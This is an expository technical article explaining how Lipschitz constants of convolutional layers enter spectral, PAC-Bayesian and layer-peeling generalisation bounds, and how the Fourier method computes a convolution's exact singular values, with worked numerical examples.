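# Lipschitz constants of convolutional layers and generalisation bounds for convolutional networks

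## Background: convolutions, Lipschitz constants and generalisation bounds

A convolutional neural network is a model, used mostly to classify images, whose main layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The Lipschitz constant of such a layer is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. A generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on how much worse a trained network does on new images than on its training images.

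The current link between Lipschitz constants and generalisation dates from *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, in which Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved a generalisation bound that grows with the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Their theorem treats every layer as a general matrix, although a convolution is a highly structured one, and much of the later work tries to make the bound reflect that structure. The resulting bounds are still mostly too large to serve as guarantees, so it is unclear what they explain.

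### Dense and convolutional layers

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build such classifiers as networks of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function. The usual choice today is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In a dense layer, every neuron receives every input. Before the activation, the layer computes Mx + b, where the matrix M has a separate trainable weight for each pair of input and output.

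A dense layer treats all the axes of the data alike, so it makes no use of which pixels in an image are neighbours (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). A convolutional layer does use this information. Its trainable weights form a small array K, the kernel, which contains one filter per output channel. (A channel is one view of the image, such as the red values of a colour photograph.) Each filter slides across the image, and at each position the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values in the patch underneath, across all input channels, and adds up the products. Using the same weights at every position is called weight sharing.

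The size of the output also depends on the stride and the padding. The stride t is the distance between neighbouring positions of the filter. Padding extends the image at its border, with zeros in zero padding and with values from the opposite edge in circular padding. For an image of width d, a kernel of width k and p zeros on each side, the output has width ⌊(d + 2p − k)/t⌋ + 1.

A one-dimensional example is small enough to write out. Take an input of length 5, a kernel (w₁, w₂, w₃), stride 1 and no padding. The filter fits in three positions, so the output has length 3, and the whole operation is multiplication by this matrix:

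```
w₁  w₂  w₃  0   0
0   w₁  w₂  w₃  0
0   0   w₁  w₂  w₃
```

This is the unrolled matrix, which *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (Graf, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) writes as M_K. Nine of its fifteen entries can be nonzero, but it has only three free weights, whereas a dense layer from five inputs to three outputs has fifteen. The ratio of dense to convolutional weights grows quickly with the size of the image. A convolutional layer with a 3 × 3 kernel that maps a 32 × 32 colour image to 64 channels of the same size has 1,728 free weights, while a dense layer between the same spaces has about 201 million.

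### The Lipschitz constant

A function f has Lipschitz constant s if s is the smallest number for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ s ‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v.

Distances are Euclidean unless stated otherwise. For a linear layer, the bias cancels in the difference between two outputs, leaving M(u − v), so the Lipschitz constant is the largest value of ‖Mz‖/‖z‖ over all non-zero vectors z. The singular value decomposition factors M into a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. Rotations and reflections preserve length, so the constant equals the largest stretch, which is called the largest singular value, or spectral norm, of M. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states this result for dense and convolutional layers together. For a convolutional layer, M is the unrolled matrix.

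The layer's Lipschitz constant depends on the padding, so the kernel's Euclidean length alone does not determine it. If all three weights in the example are 1, the kernel's length is about 1.73. With circular padding the layer's constant is exactly 3, because a constant input comes out three times as large and no input is scaled by more. With one zero on each side the constant drops to about 2.73, and with no padding to about 2.52. These matrices are small enough to work through by hand, but the unrolled matrix of a real layer is enormous, so the practical method, which dates from 2018, uses the Fourier transform instead.

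Layers follow one another, and their constants multiply. If f has constant s₁ and g has constant s₂, then

‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ s₂ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ s₂ s₁ ‖u − v‖.

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of the constants of its parts. It can be far smaller, because successive layers need not stretch the same direction most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged and have constant 1. Five such pairs in sequence still have constant 1, while the product is 1,024. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe the product as an estimate that takes little computation but is typically "overly pessimistic".

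The parts between the linear layers usually leave the product unchanged. ReLU has constant 1, since replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. Max-pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small window, also has constant 1 if the windows do not overlap. They do not overlap when their width equals the stride, a common choice according to *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024). If the windows overlap and each pixel appears in at most m of them, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the constant is at most √m. (*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) gives the cruder figure m.) For 3 × 3 windows with stride 2, a pixel can fall in up to four windows, so the constant is at most 2. A skip connection, which adds a block's input to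 its output, changes the bound for a block with constant s from s to 1 + s.

### Margins and the gap between training and test error

The generalisation gap is a model's error on new data minus its error on the training data. For a single function fixed before the data are collected, the gap is due to sampling noise and shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. This argument does not apply to a trained model, because training selects the function to fit those examples. The usual remedy is to prove a bound that holds simultaneously for every function in a class, including the one training selects.

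Requiring the bound to hold for every function in a finite class at once loosens it surprisingly little. When the loss lies between 0 and 1, Petersen and Zech show that with probability at least 1 − δ every function in a class of size H has a gap of at most √((log H + log(2/δ))/(2n)). With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and a million functions, the bound is about 1.4 percentage points. But a network's weights are real numbers, so its class is infinite, and the bound needs some other measure of richness in place of log H.

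The loss needs adjusting too. The natural loss for a classifier is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and it jumps: two networks with almost identical scores can disagree about the class. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, give this discontinuity as the reason for using a continuous substitute. The substitute relies on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means a correct prediction. For a chosen level γ > 0, the ramp loss is

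- 1 when the margin is negative,
- 1 − margin/γ when the margin lies between 0 and γ,
- 0 when the margin exceeds γ.

The ramp loss is never below the true error, so an upper bound on it also bounds the true error. It changes by at most 2/γ times the change in the scores, so networks with similar scores have similar losses.

Rademacher complexity measures how rich a class is on the data at hand. Assign each training example a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and ask how well the best function in the class can line up with the signs:

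ℜ(F) = E [ max over h in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ, yᵢ) ].

(Strictly the maximum is a supremum.) A class with one member scores zero, because the signs cancel on average. Write F_γ for the class of ramp losses that a family of networks can produce. Bartlett and colleagues start from the following margin bound, which follows from standard results on Rademacher complexity. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every network f in the family satisfies

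test error ≤ average ramp loss on the training set + 2 ℜ(F_γ) + 3 √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

Their main text has log(1/δ) in the last term, but their proof and the restatement by Graf and colleagues have log(2/δ). The difference is immaterial because, for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.02 and only the other two terms matter.

*Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) explains that raising γ increases the training term, because more examples fall short of the required margin, but reduces the complexity term. γ also has to be judged relative to the network's Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin and the Lipschitz constant ten times larger, but leaves their ratio and the network's predictions unchanged. The same ratio also determines a robustness guarantee. Brau and colleagues note that if a network has Lipschitz constant s, no change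 to a correctly classified image smaller than margin/(√2 s) can alter the prediction.

The complexity term is useless if the class is too large. Networks of standard size can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly. If a class can classify any chosen subset of the training examples correctly with margin γ and misclassify the rest, its losses can match every pattern of signs as well as values between 0 and 1 allow. Its Rademacher complexity is then 1/2, and the middle term alone equals 1. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that merely counting the labellings a network can produce will not explain generalisation, so they restrict the class by the sizes of the weight matrices instead of allowing all possible weights.

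### Covering numbers

Covering numbers let us approximate an infinite class of functions by a finite one. The covering number at scale ε is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within distance ε of one of them. For networks, the distance between two functions is usually the square root of the sum of squared differences between their outputs on the n training inputs.

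Covering the weights themselves shows the sizes involved. It takes ten points to get within 0.1 of any number between −1 and 1. Covering the three weights of the small convolution to the same precision takes 10³ combinations, and covering the fifteen weights of the matching dense layer takes 10¹⁵. The bounds depend on the natural logarithm of these counts, which is about 7 for the convolution and 35 for the dense layer. These differ by a factor of five, the ratio of free weights.

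Dudley's entropy integral converts covering numbers into Rademacher complexity. In the version that Bartlett and colleagues prove, for functions with values between 0 and 1 and a class that includes the zero function,

ℜ(F) ≤ 4α/√n + (12/n) ∫ √(log N(F, ε)) dε, with ε running from α to √n,

where N(F, ε) is the covering number and α > 0 is free, to be set wherever the right-hand side is smallest. The proof uses a whole series of covers, each twice as fine as the one before. It reaches any given function by a chain of steps, from a coarse approximation to a finer one and so on. At each scale there are only finitely many possible steps, and the best alignment of finitely many vectors with random signs grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Fine covers contain many functions but the steps between them are short. The integral adds up these contributions, and the term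 with α pays for stopping the chain at a finite scale.

The resulting complexity bound depends on how fast the covering number N grows as ε shrinks. If log N is at most R²/ε², where R combines weight norms with the size of the data, setting α = 1/√n bounds the complexity by 4/n + 12 R log(n)/n. This bound falls roughly like 1/√n, because R includes the Euclidean length of the whole training set, which grows like √n. If log N instead grows like the number of parameters W times a logarithm of 1/ε, the bound is of order √(W/n), up to logarithms, and weight norms enter only inside the logarithm. Nong and Ledent accordingly divide the literature into norm-based and parameter-counting bounds.

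It remains to cover a whole network, and here the Lipschitz constants come in. Take two layers, f followed by g, where g has constant s. Choose an f̂ from the first layer's cover within ε₁ of f. Then run the data through f̂ and choose a ĝ within ε₂ of g on those outputs. The triangle inequality splits the total error into two parts:

‖g(f) − ĝ(f̂)‖ ≤ ‖g(f) − g(f̂)‖ + ‖g(f̂) − ĝ(f̂)‖ ≤ s ε₁ + ε₂.

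So the pairs (f̂, ĝ) cover the two-layer network at radius s ε₁ + ε₂, and the number of pairs is at most the product of the two layers' covering numbers. Graf and colleagues state this as a general lemma, along with a similar lemma for sums of functions, which handles skip connections. Repeating the step gives a cover for a network of any depth, and choosing the radii well then gives the 2017 theorem for dense networks.

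An error made in layer i passes through every later layer, which can multiply it by the product of their Lipschitz constants. In a ten-layer network whose layers each have constant 2, an error in the first layer can grow by a factor of 2⁹ = 512, so the first layer's cover must be 512 times finer than the accuracy wanted at the output. When log N grows like 1/ε², this makes the first layer's contribution about 262,000 times larger. This is a worst case, since it relies on the same product of constants that was far too large for the two layers that cancelled each other.

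A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a function class small. Luo and colleagues summarise the theory by saying that Rademacher complexity is proportional to the Lipschitz constant, which is fair but leaves out a good deal. On bounded data, limiting the constant makes the covering number finite, but even for functions with constant 1 it can be extremely large when the data have thousands of dimensions. Bounds for networks therefore include another factor besides the product of Lipschitz constants, either a norm of the weights or a count of them. Weight sharing can help mainly by reducing this factor.

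### Vacuous bounds

A bound is vacuous when it permits an error rate of 100% or more, because every classifier satisfies it. This happens easily. A standard 18-layer residual network has about 11 million parameters, so with 50,000 training images √(W/n) is about 15, before any constants or logarithms. A bound slightly below 100% is not much use in practice either, since random guessing among ten equally common classes has an error rate of 90%.

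Graf and colleagues call the guarantees from this kind of argument "typically vacuous" but defend studying them because the quantities that drive the bounds, such as weight norms and Lipschitz constants, can be informative even when the bounds are vacuous. This is an empirical claim that needs testing against measured test error. Bounds have become smaller, but Nong and Ledent reported in November 2026 that theirs remain vacuous for large, deep networks at realistic scale. They say the same of all bounds that cover a whole class of functions without a data-dependent prior, meaning a preference among networks that is informed by data. The non-vacuous bounds that exist for practical architectures rely on such priors or on compressing the network first.

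## Bounds for dense networks, 2015 to 2018, and what they lose on convolutions

### The spectral bound of 2017

Bartlett and colleagues consider a network that alternates weight matrices A₁, …, A_L with fixed activation functions. It has no biases. To keep the formulas short, assume that every activation has Lipschitz constant 1 and sends zero to zero, as ReLU does. Write s_i for the spectral norm of A_i, and choose a reference matrix A_i⁰ before looking at the data. The usual choice is the layer's initial weights. The distance from initialisation is then

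b_i = the sum, over the rows of A_i − A_i⁰, of each row's Euclidean length.

This is a (2,1) norm grouped by output neuron, because each row holds the incoming weights of one neuron. If no input is longer than B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every such network and every γ > 0 satisfy

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + Õ( B R/(γ√n) + √(log(1/δ)/n) ),

where R = (s₁ s₂ ⋯ s_L) · ( Σᵢ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

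The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms of n and of h, the width of the widest layer. The first factor of R is the product of Lipschitz constants from the previous section. The second measures how much the weights moved, relative to each layer's spectral norm. Bartlett and colleagues first prove the bound for fixed limits on these norms and then apply it to a grid of limits at once, so it holds for whatever norms the trained network has.

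The hidden constants matter when computing the bound's numerical value. In the explicit version, the complexity term is 72 · ln(n) · ln(2h) · B R/(γ√n). With 50,000 training images and a widest layer of 65,536 values (64 channels of 32 × 32), the factor multiplying B R/γ is about 41. Tracking the constants more carefully in the same proof reduces it to about 11. With zero reference matrices, B R/γ is at least 0.7 for any network that reaches margin γ on at least one example, so the guarantee is vacuous for all such networks at this sample size. The theorem still provides a formula for comparing networks.

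Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained it once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms tracked the generalisation gap across the two runs, but it kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth. Margins divided by R were also clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones, while the raw margins looked similar. These results are encouraging, but they come from one architecture, and random labels are an extreme contrast to true ones.

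### How the proof works

The first step is to cover a single layer using Maurey's sparsification lemma, which approximates a weighted sum of many vectors by a scaled average of a few of them. Let U = Σⱼ aⱼVⱼ, where the coefficients aⱼ are non-negative with total T and each Vⱼ has length at most 1. If we draw m vectors independently, picking Vⱼ with probability aⱼ/T each time, and multiply their average by T, the expected result is exactly U. Because the draws are independent, their errors partly cancel, and the expected squared error is at most T²/m. At least one outcome has a squared error no larger than the expected value, so some scaled average of m vectors lies within T/√m of U. With N vectors to draw from, there are at most N^m such averages, and these form the cover.

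For a layer, U is the array of all the layer's outputs on the training set. The building blocks Vⱼ are the outputs of layers with a single non-zero weight, positive or negative, rescaled to length 1. A layer with h inputs and h outputs has 2h² of them. The coefficient of a block is the size of the weight times the length of the corresponding input coordinate across the training set. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the coefficients belonging to one neuron add up to at most the Euclidean length of its weights times ‖X‖, the Euclidean length of the whole set of inputs to the layer. Adding over neurons produces the (2,1) norm, so T ≤ b‖X‖. An error of ε then needs m = b²‖X‖²/ε² draws, rounded up:

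log N(layer, ε) ≤ ⌈b²‖X‖²/ε²⌉ · log(2h²).

The number of weights appears only inside the logarithm. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs and an allowed error of one tenth of b‖X‖, a hundred draws suffice, and the logarithm of the covering number is at most about 1,451. With a grid over the individual weights, it would be at least one million, because each weight would add at least one unit. The cover can also be centred on the initial weights instead of on zero, which shifts all its members by the same amount, so b can be a distance from initialisation.

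Next come the other layers. As the previous section showed, later layers can multiply an error in layer i by s_{i+1}⋯s_L. Earlier layers matter too, because they can stretch the data that reach layer i to a length of ‖X‖ s₁⋯s_{i−1}. Between them these two effects bring in the constant of every layer except layer i itself. Let p_i be the share of the final error ε that layer i may cause, so that the shares add up to 1. The covering number of the whole network then satisfies, up to rounding,

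log N(network, ε) ≤ (‖X‖² log(2h²)/ε²) · (s₁⋯s_L)² · Σᵢ (b_i/s_i)²/p_i².

It remains to choose the shares. The sum is smallest when p_i is proportional to (b_i/s_i)^(2/3), and it then equals (Σᵢ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3))³. Dudley's integral takes the square root of log N, which turns the outer power 3 into 3/2. The gain over an equal split is real but modest. With two layers whose ratios b_i/s_i are 8 and 1, the best shares are 4/5 and 1/5 and the sum is 125, against 260 for equal shares. (The proof drops the rounding in Maurey's lemma. Graf and colleagues put it back, and found that this does not affect how the bound scales.)

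Bartlett and colleagues stress that the bound depends explicitly on depth and width only through logarithms, but its norm terms also depend on both. When the reference matrices are zero, b_i/s_i is at least 1, so the second factor of R is at least L^(3/2). Even if the product of spectral norms were 1, the bound would be useless once the depth reached about the cube root of n, which is 37 layers for 50,000 images.

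The (2,1) norm depends implicitly on width. An h × h orthogonal matrix has spectral norm 1 and h rows of length 1, so the ratio of its (2,1) norm to its spectral norm is h. With L such layers the bound is of order L^(3/2) h/√n, while counting parameters gives only √(W/n) = L^(1/2) h/√n. A norm-based bound can therefore be smaller than the parameter-counting bound only when the weights are concentrated in a few neurons or a few directions.

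### The PAC-Bayesian version

Shortly afterwards, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, derived a similar bound with a much shorter proof that does not use covering numbers. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the error of a randomised predictor, here a trained network with random noise added to its weights. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of noisy weights is from a prior distribution fixed before training. If the prior and the noise are both Gaussians centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the divergence is the sum of squared weights divided by 2σ², so more noise gives a smaller bound. But the noise must be small enough that, with probability at least one half, no output changes by γ/4 or more on any input. The guarantee then also applies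 to the network without noise.

The spectral norms determine how much noise is allowed. Add a matrix U_i to each layer, with spectral norm ‖U_i‖ at most s_i/L. Neyshabur and colleagues show by induction over the layers that the output changes by at most

e · B · (s₁⋯s_L) · Σᵢ ‖U_i‖/s_i.

A Gaussian noise matrix of size h × h has spectral norm of about σ√h, up to logarithms. Solving for the largest permitted σ and inserting it into the divergence gives a complexity term of order

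(B/(γ√n)) · (s₁⋯s_L) · L√h · ( Σᵢ ‖A_i‖_F²/s_i² )^(1/2),

where ‖A_i‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Logarithms are again left out.

The PAC-Bayesian bound is never better than the covering bound, apart from logarithmic factors, because the sum of a matrix's row lengths, its (2,1) norm, is at most √h times its Frobenius norm. The two are equal when all neurons have weight vectors of equal length. The first preprint by Bartlett and colleagues used the sum of the absolute values of all weights in place of the (2,1) norm, and in that version either bound could be the smaller one. The PAC-Bayesian argument has lasted because it is easy to modify, for instance by changing the noise or the prior. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still restates the theorem among the results it builds on.

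### Layer peeling

An older method works on the Rademacher complexity directly. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, remove one layer at a time. Suppose the network has a single output and F_i is the limit on the Frobenius norm of layer i. For given earlier layers, the last layer lines up best with the random signs when its weights point along the signed average of the activations it receives. Its contribution is then F_L times the length of that average. The average still contains a ReLU, and a standard contraction lemma removes it at the cost of a factor of 2. What is left has the same form as before with one layer fewer. Repeating the step down to the input gives

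Rademacher complexity ≤ 2^(L−1) · B · F₁F₂⋯F_L/√n.

The method gives bounds for a family of norms. The bounds do not depend on width when the norm is the Frobenius norm or the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron, but all of them include the power of two.

It took a small change to remove it. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, peel the layers inside an exponential function and take the logarithm at the end. Each layer still costs a factor of 2, but the factors now collect inside the logarithm, where 2^L becomes L log 2. Tuning the scale of the exponential reduces this further, to a square root:

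Rademacher complexity ≤ B · (√(2L log 2) + 1) · F₁F₂⋯F_L/√n.

For ten layers, the factor in front of the norms falls from 512 to 4.7. The same method works with the largest row ℓ1 norm, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the weight matrix. If this norm is at most M_i in layer i and the input has D values, the complexity is at most 2B √(L + 1 + log D) · M₁M₂⋯M_L/√n.

This bound has a factor of √L where the spectral bound has L^(3/2), but its product uses Frobenius norms instead of spectral norms. A matrix's Frobenius norm is never smaller than its spectral norm and can be √h times as large. A layer with an orthogonal weight matrix of width 1,000 contributes a factor of about 32 to the Frobenius product and a factor of 1 to the spectral one. Such a layer also increases the spectral bound, but through a sum, which grows far more slowly with depth than a product does.

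Golowich and colleagues also prove a bound that does not depend on depth or width, provided the product of the layers' Frobenius norms stays bounded. They acknowledge that this condition is restrictive, because if each of the L layers has Frobenius norm 2 or more, the product is at least 2^L.

### Applying the bounds to a convolution

A convolution is multiplication by its unrolled matrix M_K, so all of these theorems hold for convolutional layers with no change to their proofs. Each row of M_K holds the weights of one filter at one position. With circular padding and a stride t that divides the image width d, each filter appears in (d/t)² rows, and this count determines how the norms of M_K scale.

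- The squared Frobenius norm adds up all squared weights, and each weight occurs (d/t)² times. The Frobenius norm is therefore d/t times that of the kernel.
- The (2,1) norm by output neuron adds up row lengths. Each filter's Euclidean length occurs (d/t)² times, so the norm is (d/t)² times the sum of the filters' lengths.
- The largest row ℓ1 norm is a maximum over rows, and repeating a row does not change a maximum. It equals the largest ℓ1 norm of any filter.

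With zero padding, the rows at the border lose a few weights, so the first two factors are slightly smaller. The factor for the (2,1) norm also depends on how the kernel's weights are grouped. Graf and colleagues compute a separate length across the input channels for each filter and each of its k² positions, and show that for stride 1 the unrolled norm is at least d²/k times the sum of those lengths.

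For example, suppose a convolutional layer with 64 input channels applies 64 filters of size 3 × 3 to a 32 × 32 image with stride 1. Each filter has 576 weights. Suppose also that every weight is +1/24 or −1/24, so each filter has Euclidean length 1, and that the signs are arranged to make the filters orthogonal. The table compares the kernel, written as a matrix with one row per filter, with the unrolled matrix for two image sizes.

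| Norm | Kernel, 64 × 576 | Unrolled, 32 × 32 image | Unrolled, 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | 8 | 256 | 1,792 |
| (2,1), by output neuron | 64 | 65,536 | 3,211,264 |
| Largest row ℓ1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Spectral | 1 | between 1 and 3 | between 1 and 3 |

The (2,1) norm counts each filter 1,024 times, once per position. If all layers work at this resolution, the 2017 bound with zero reference matrices is 1,024 times larger than if each filter counted once. Since the bound shrinks like 1/√n, making up for that factor would take about a million times as many training images. A stride of 2 reduces the number of positions to 256, and pooling also reduces it for later layers, but neither reduces it for the early layers that work at full resolution.

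The waste comes from the cover. Maurey's lemma, applied to M_K, builds an approximation out of single entries of the unrolled matrix and treats the 1,024 copies of each weight as separate weights. The resulting cover therefore also handles layers that have the same (2,1) norm but use a different filter at every position, and nearly all of these are not convolutions. The cover is larger mainly because of the number of draws, which grows with the square of the norm. The number of building blocks also rises, from 73,728 to about 8.6 billion, but only its logarithm matters, and that only doubles.

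The PAC-Bayesian bound also grows by a factor of 1,024. Its norm grows by a factor of 32, and its √h term contributes another 32 because the width h is 65,536 for the unrolled layer, compared with 64 filters in the kernel. The bound allows for independent noise on every entry of the unrolled matrix, including the entries that are always zero in a convolution.

The Frobenius version of layer peeling degrades most, because it multiplies the norms of the layers. Each layer contributes a factor of 32, so ten layers contribute 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵. *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Long and Sedghi, 2019) gives a case where this bound grows like (cd)^L, where c is the number of channels. The improvement in depth dependence from 2^L to √L is small by comparison.

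The row ℓ1 bound is the exception, according to *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues, 2019), because it does not depend explicitly on how often the layer applies a filter. It grows with the size of the patch instead. In the example, each layer contributes a factor of 24 to the product, while its Lipschitz constant is at most 3. Over ten layers, that gives about 6 × 10¹³, compared with at most 59,049. For some networks the ℓ1 product is the smaller of the two, but Graf and colleagues report that this is not typical in practice. The theorem also requires activations that act on each value separately, which excludes pooling, as Ledent and colleagues point out.

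### Why the spectral norm escapes

The spectral norm of the unrolled matrix hardly depends on the image size, and the reason is short. Write the kernel as a matrix with one row per filter, as in the table, and let σ be the spectral norm of that small matrix. At each position the layer multiplies one patch by the small matrix, so the output there is at most σ times as long as the patch. Squaring and adding over positions gives

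‖output‖² ≤ σ² · (sum of the squared lengths of all patches) ≤ σ² k² ‖input‖²,

because each pixel lies in at most k² patches. The layer's constant is therefore at most kσ. It is also at least σ, since an input that is zero outside one well-chosen patch already reaches that value. A larger image has more positions, but it also has more input to spread over them, and the ratio of output length to input length stays within the same limits. The Frobenius and (2,1) norms add up over positions and never divide by the size of the input.

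Long and Sedghi compare the two kinds of norm on the same change of weights. They start from convolutions that return their input unchanged, with c channels, k × k kernels and d × d images, and add 1/k² to every weight of every kernel. Ignoring the border, the spectral norm of the change is c, whatever the image size, while the (2,1) norm is c^(3/2) d²/k. With 64 channels, 3 × 3 kernels and 32 × 32 images, the norms are 64 and about 175,000. So the product of Lipschitz constants in the 2017 bound already accounts for the convolutional structure, and the dependence on image size comes from the other factor, which contains the (2,1) norms.

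That other factor cannot be dropped for general networks, although dropping it would solve the problem. Golowich and colleagues proved that limiting only the spectral norms leaves an extra factor of √h in the worst-case complexity. A lower bound in the 2017 paper shows that the product itself has to stay as well. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, a 2023 follow-up, needs norm limits only on the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the rest, so the image size enters only once. But it builds on a result for linear predictors in which the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the squared norm limit divided by the squared accuracy. For a first layer on 32 × 32 images, unrolling multiplies that exponent by 1,024.

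## The exact Lipschitz constant of a convolution, from 2018

The limits σ and kσ leave the constant of a single 3 × 3 layer uncertain by a factor of 3, and the product over ten such layers uncertain by a factor of 59,049. Sedghi, Gupta and Long removed this uncertainty for layers with circular padding and stride 1 in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018), by computing every singular value of the unrolled matrix without building the matrix.

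### One small matrix per frequency

Start with one channel and one dimension, and let the input be a wave with the value e^{iωj} at position j. (The complex notation keeps track of a sine and a cosine together.) The frequency ω is the angle by which the wave advances from one pixel to the next. A filter with weights w_p turns this input into

Σ_p w_p e^{iω(j+p)} = h(ω) · e^{iωj}, where h(ω) = Σ_p w_p e^{iωp}.

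The output is the same wave multiplied by the number h(ω), the filter's frequency response. Circular padding joins the two ends of the input, so a wave fits only if ω is a multiple of 2π/d. There are d such waves, all perpendicular to one another, and every input of length d is a weighted sum of them. Since the filter rescales each wave separately by |h(ω)|, the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest |h(ω)| over these d frequencies.

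An image works the same way, except that each wave has a horizontal and a vertical frequency, so there are d² waves. With several channels, each input channel can carry the same wave at a different strength, and the layer mixes these strengths. Write K[p, q] for the matrix of weights at position (p, q) of the kernel, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. At frequency (ω₁, ω₂) the layer multiplies the vector of input strengths by the matrix

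P(ω₁, ω₂) = Σ_{p,q} K[p, q] e^{i(pω₁ + qω₂)}.

A convolution mixes channels but not frequencies, so in the basis of waves the unrolled matrix splits into d² separate blocks, each as large as the number of channels. Changing to this basis preserves lengths, so the singular values of M_K are exactly those of all the blocks taken together, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of any block.

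### The algorithm and its cost

For a layer with c input and c output channels, the computation has four steps.

1. For each of the c² pairs of channels, extend the k × k array of weights to d × d with zeros.
2. Apply a two-dimensional fast Fourier transform to each of these arrays. The result is the response of that pair at all d² frequencies.
3. At each frequency, collect the c² responses into a c × c matrix.
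4. Compute the singular values of each matrix and take the largest.

Sedghi and colleagues do all this in two lines of NumPy, a numerical library for Python. The number of operations grows like d²c²(c + log d), compared with about d⁶c³ for a direct singular value decomposition of the unrolled matrix. For 64 channels (c = 64) and a 32 × 32 image (d = 32), leaving out constant factors, their method takes about 3 × 10⁸ operations instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

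This is fast enough to measure a trained network but slow to repeat at every training step. In the same example, the decompositions take about seven times as many operations as the convolution itself, and padding the kernel turns 36,864 weights into 4.2 million numbers. Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, reduce both computation and memory by restricting the kernel to a factored form, whose singular values come from a smaller kernel with fewer channels. van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025), in *LFA applied to CNNs*, evaluate the sum for P directly instead of using a fast Fourier transform, which removes the logarithm from the operation count. This saves little when there are many channels, because the decompositions take most of the computation. Other papers, such as *Fantastic Four* (2019), use upper bounds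 that are faster to compute. The exact formula is still used, and *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) applies it to rescale kernels whenever a Fourier transform is practical.

The method can also measure how much a layer changes during training. Because unrolling is linear, applying the same four steps to the difference between the trained and initial kernels gives the spectral norm of the difference between the two unrolled matrices. Long and Sedghi propose using it to compute the distance from initialisation in their bounds.

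### Three filters worked by hand

The 3 × 3 averaging filter on a single channel, whose nine weights are all 1/9, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 because its response is largest at frequency zero. There the input is a constant image, and the response is the sum of the weights, which is 1. At any other frequency, the nine terms point in different directions in the complex plane and partly cancel, so the response is smaller. For a checkerboard, the highest-frequency pattern an image can hold, the response is 1/9.

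On a 32 × 32 image, the Frobenius norm of the unrolled matrix is √(1,024 · 9/81), or about 10.7. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, and each of the 1,024 frequencies contributes 1/9 to it on average. A larger image has more frequencies and so a larger sum, but the largest response stays at 1.

The filter (−1, 2, −1) has response 2 − 2cos ω at frequency ω, which is zero for a constant input and largest for an input that alternates between 1 and −1. On a circular input of length 8, the responses at the eight frequencies are 0, 0.59, 2, 3.41, 4, 3.41, 2 and 0.59, so the Lipschitz constant is 4. With zero padding, the two end positions each lose a neighbour, so the alternating input is no longer multiplied by 4 there. The unrolled matrix then has singular values 2 − 2cos(πj/9) for j = 1 to 8, and the largest is about 3.88.

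With more than one channel, the constants of the individual filters do not determine the constant of the layer. Consider a one-dimensional layer with one input channel and two output channels, applied to an input of even length. At frequency ω, the filter (1/2, 1/2) has a response of size |cos(ω/2)| and the filter (1/2, −1/2) has one of size |sin(ω/2)|, so each filter alone has constant 1. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, prove that for one input channel the responses combine at each frequency as the square root of the sum of their squares. If both output channels use the first filter, the layer's constant is √2. If the layer uses one of each filter, the squares add up to 1 at every frequency and the constant is 1.

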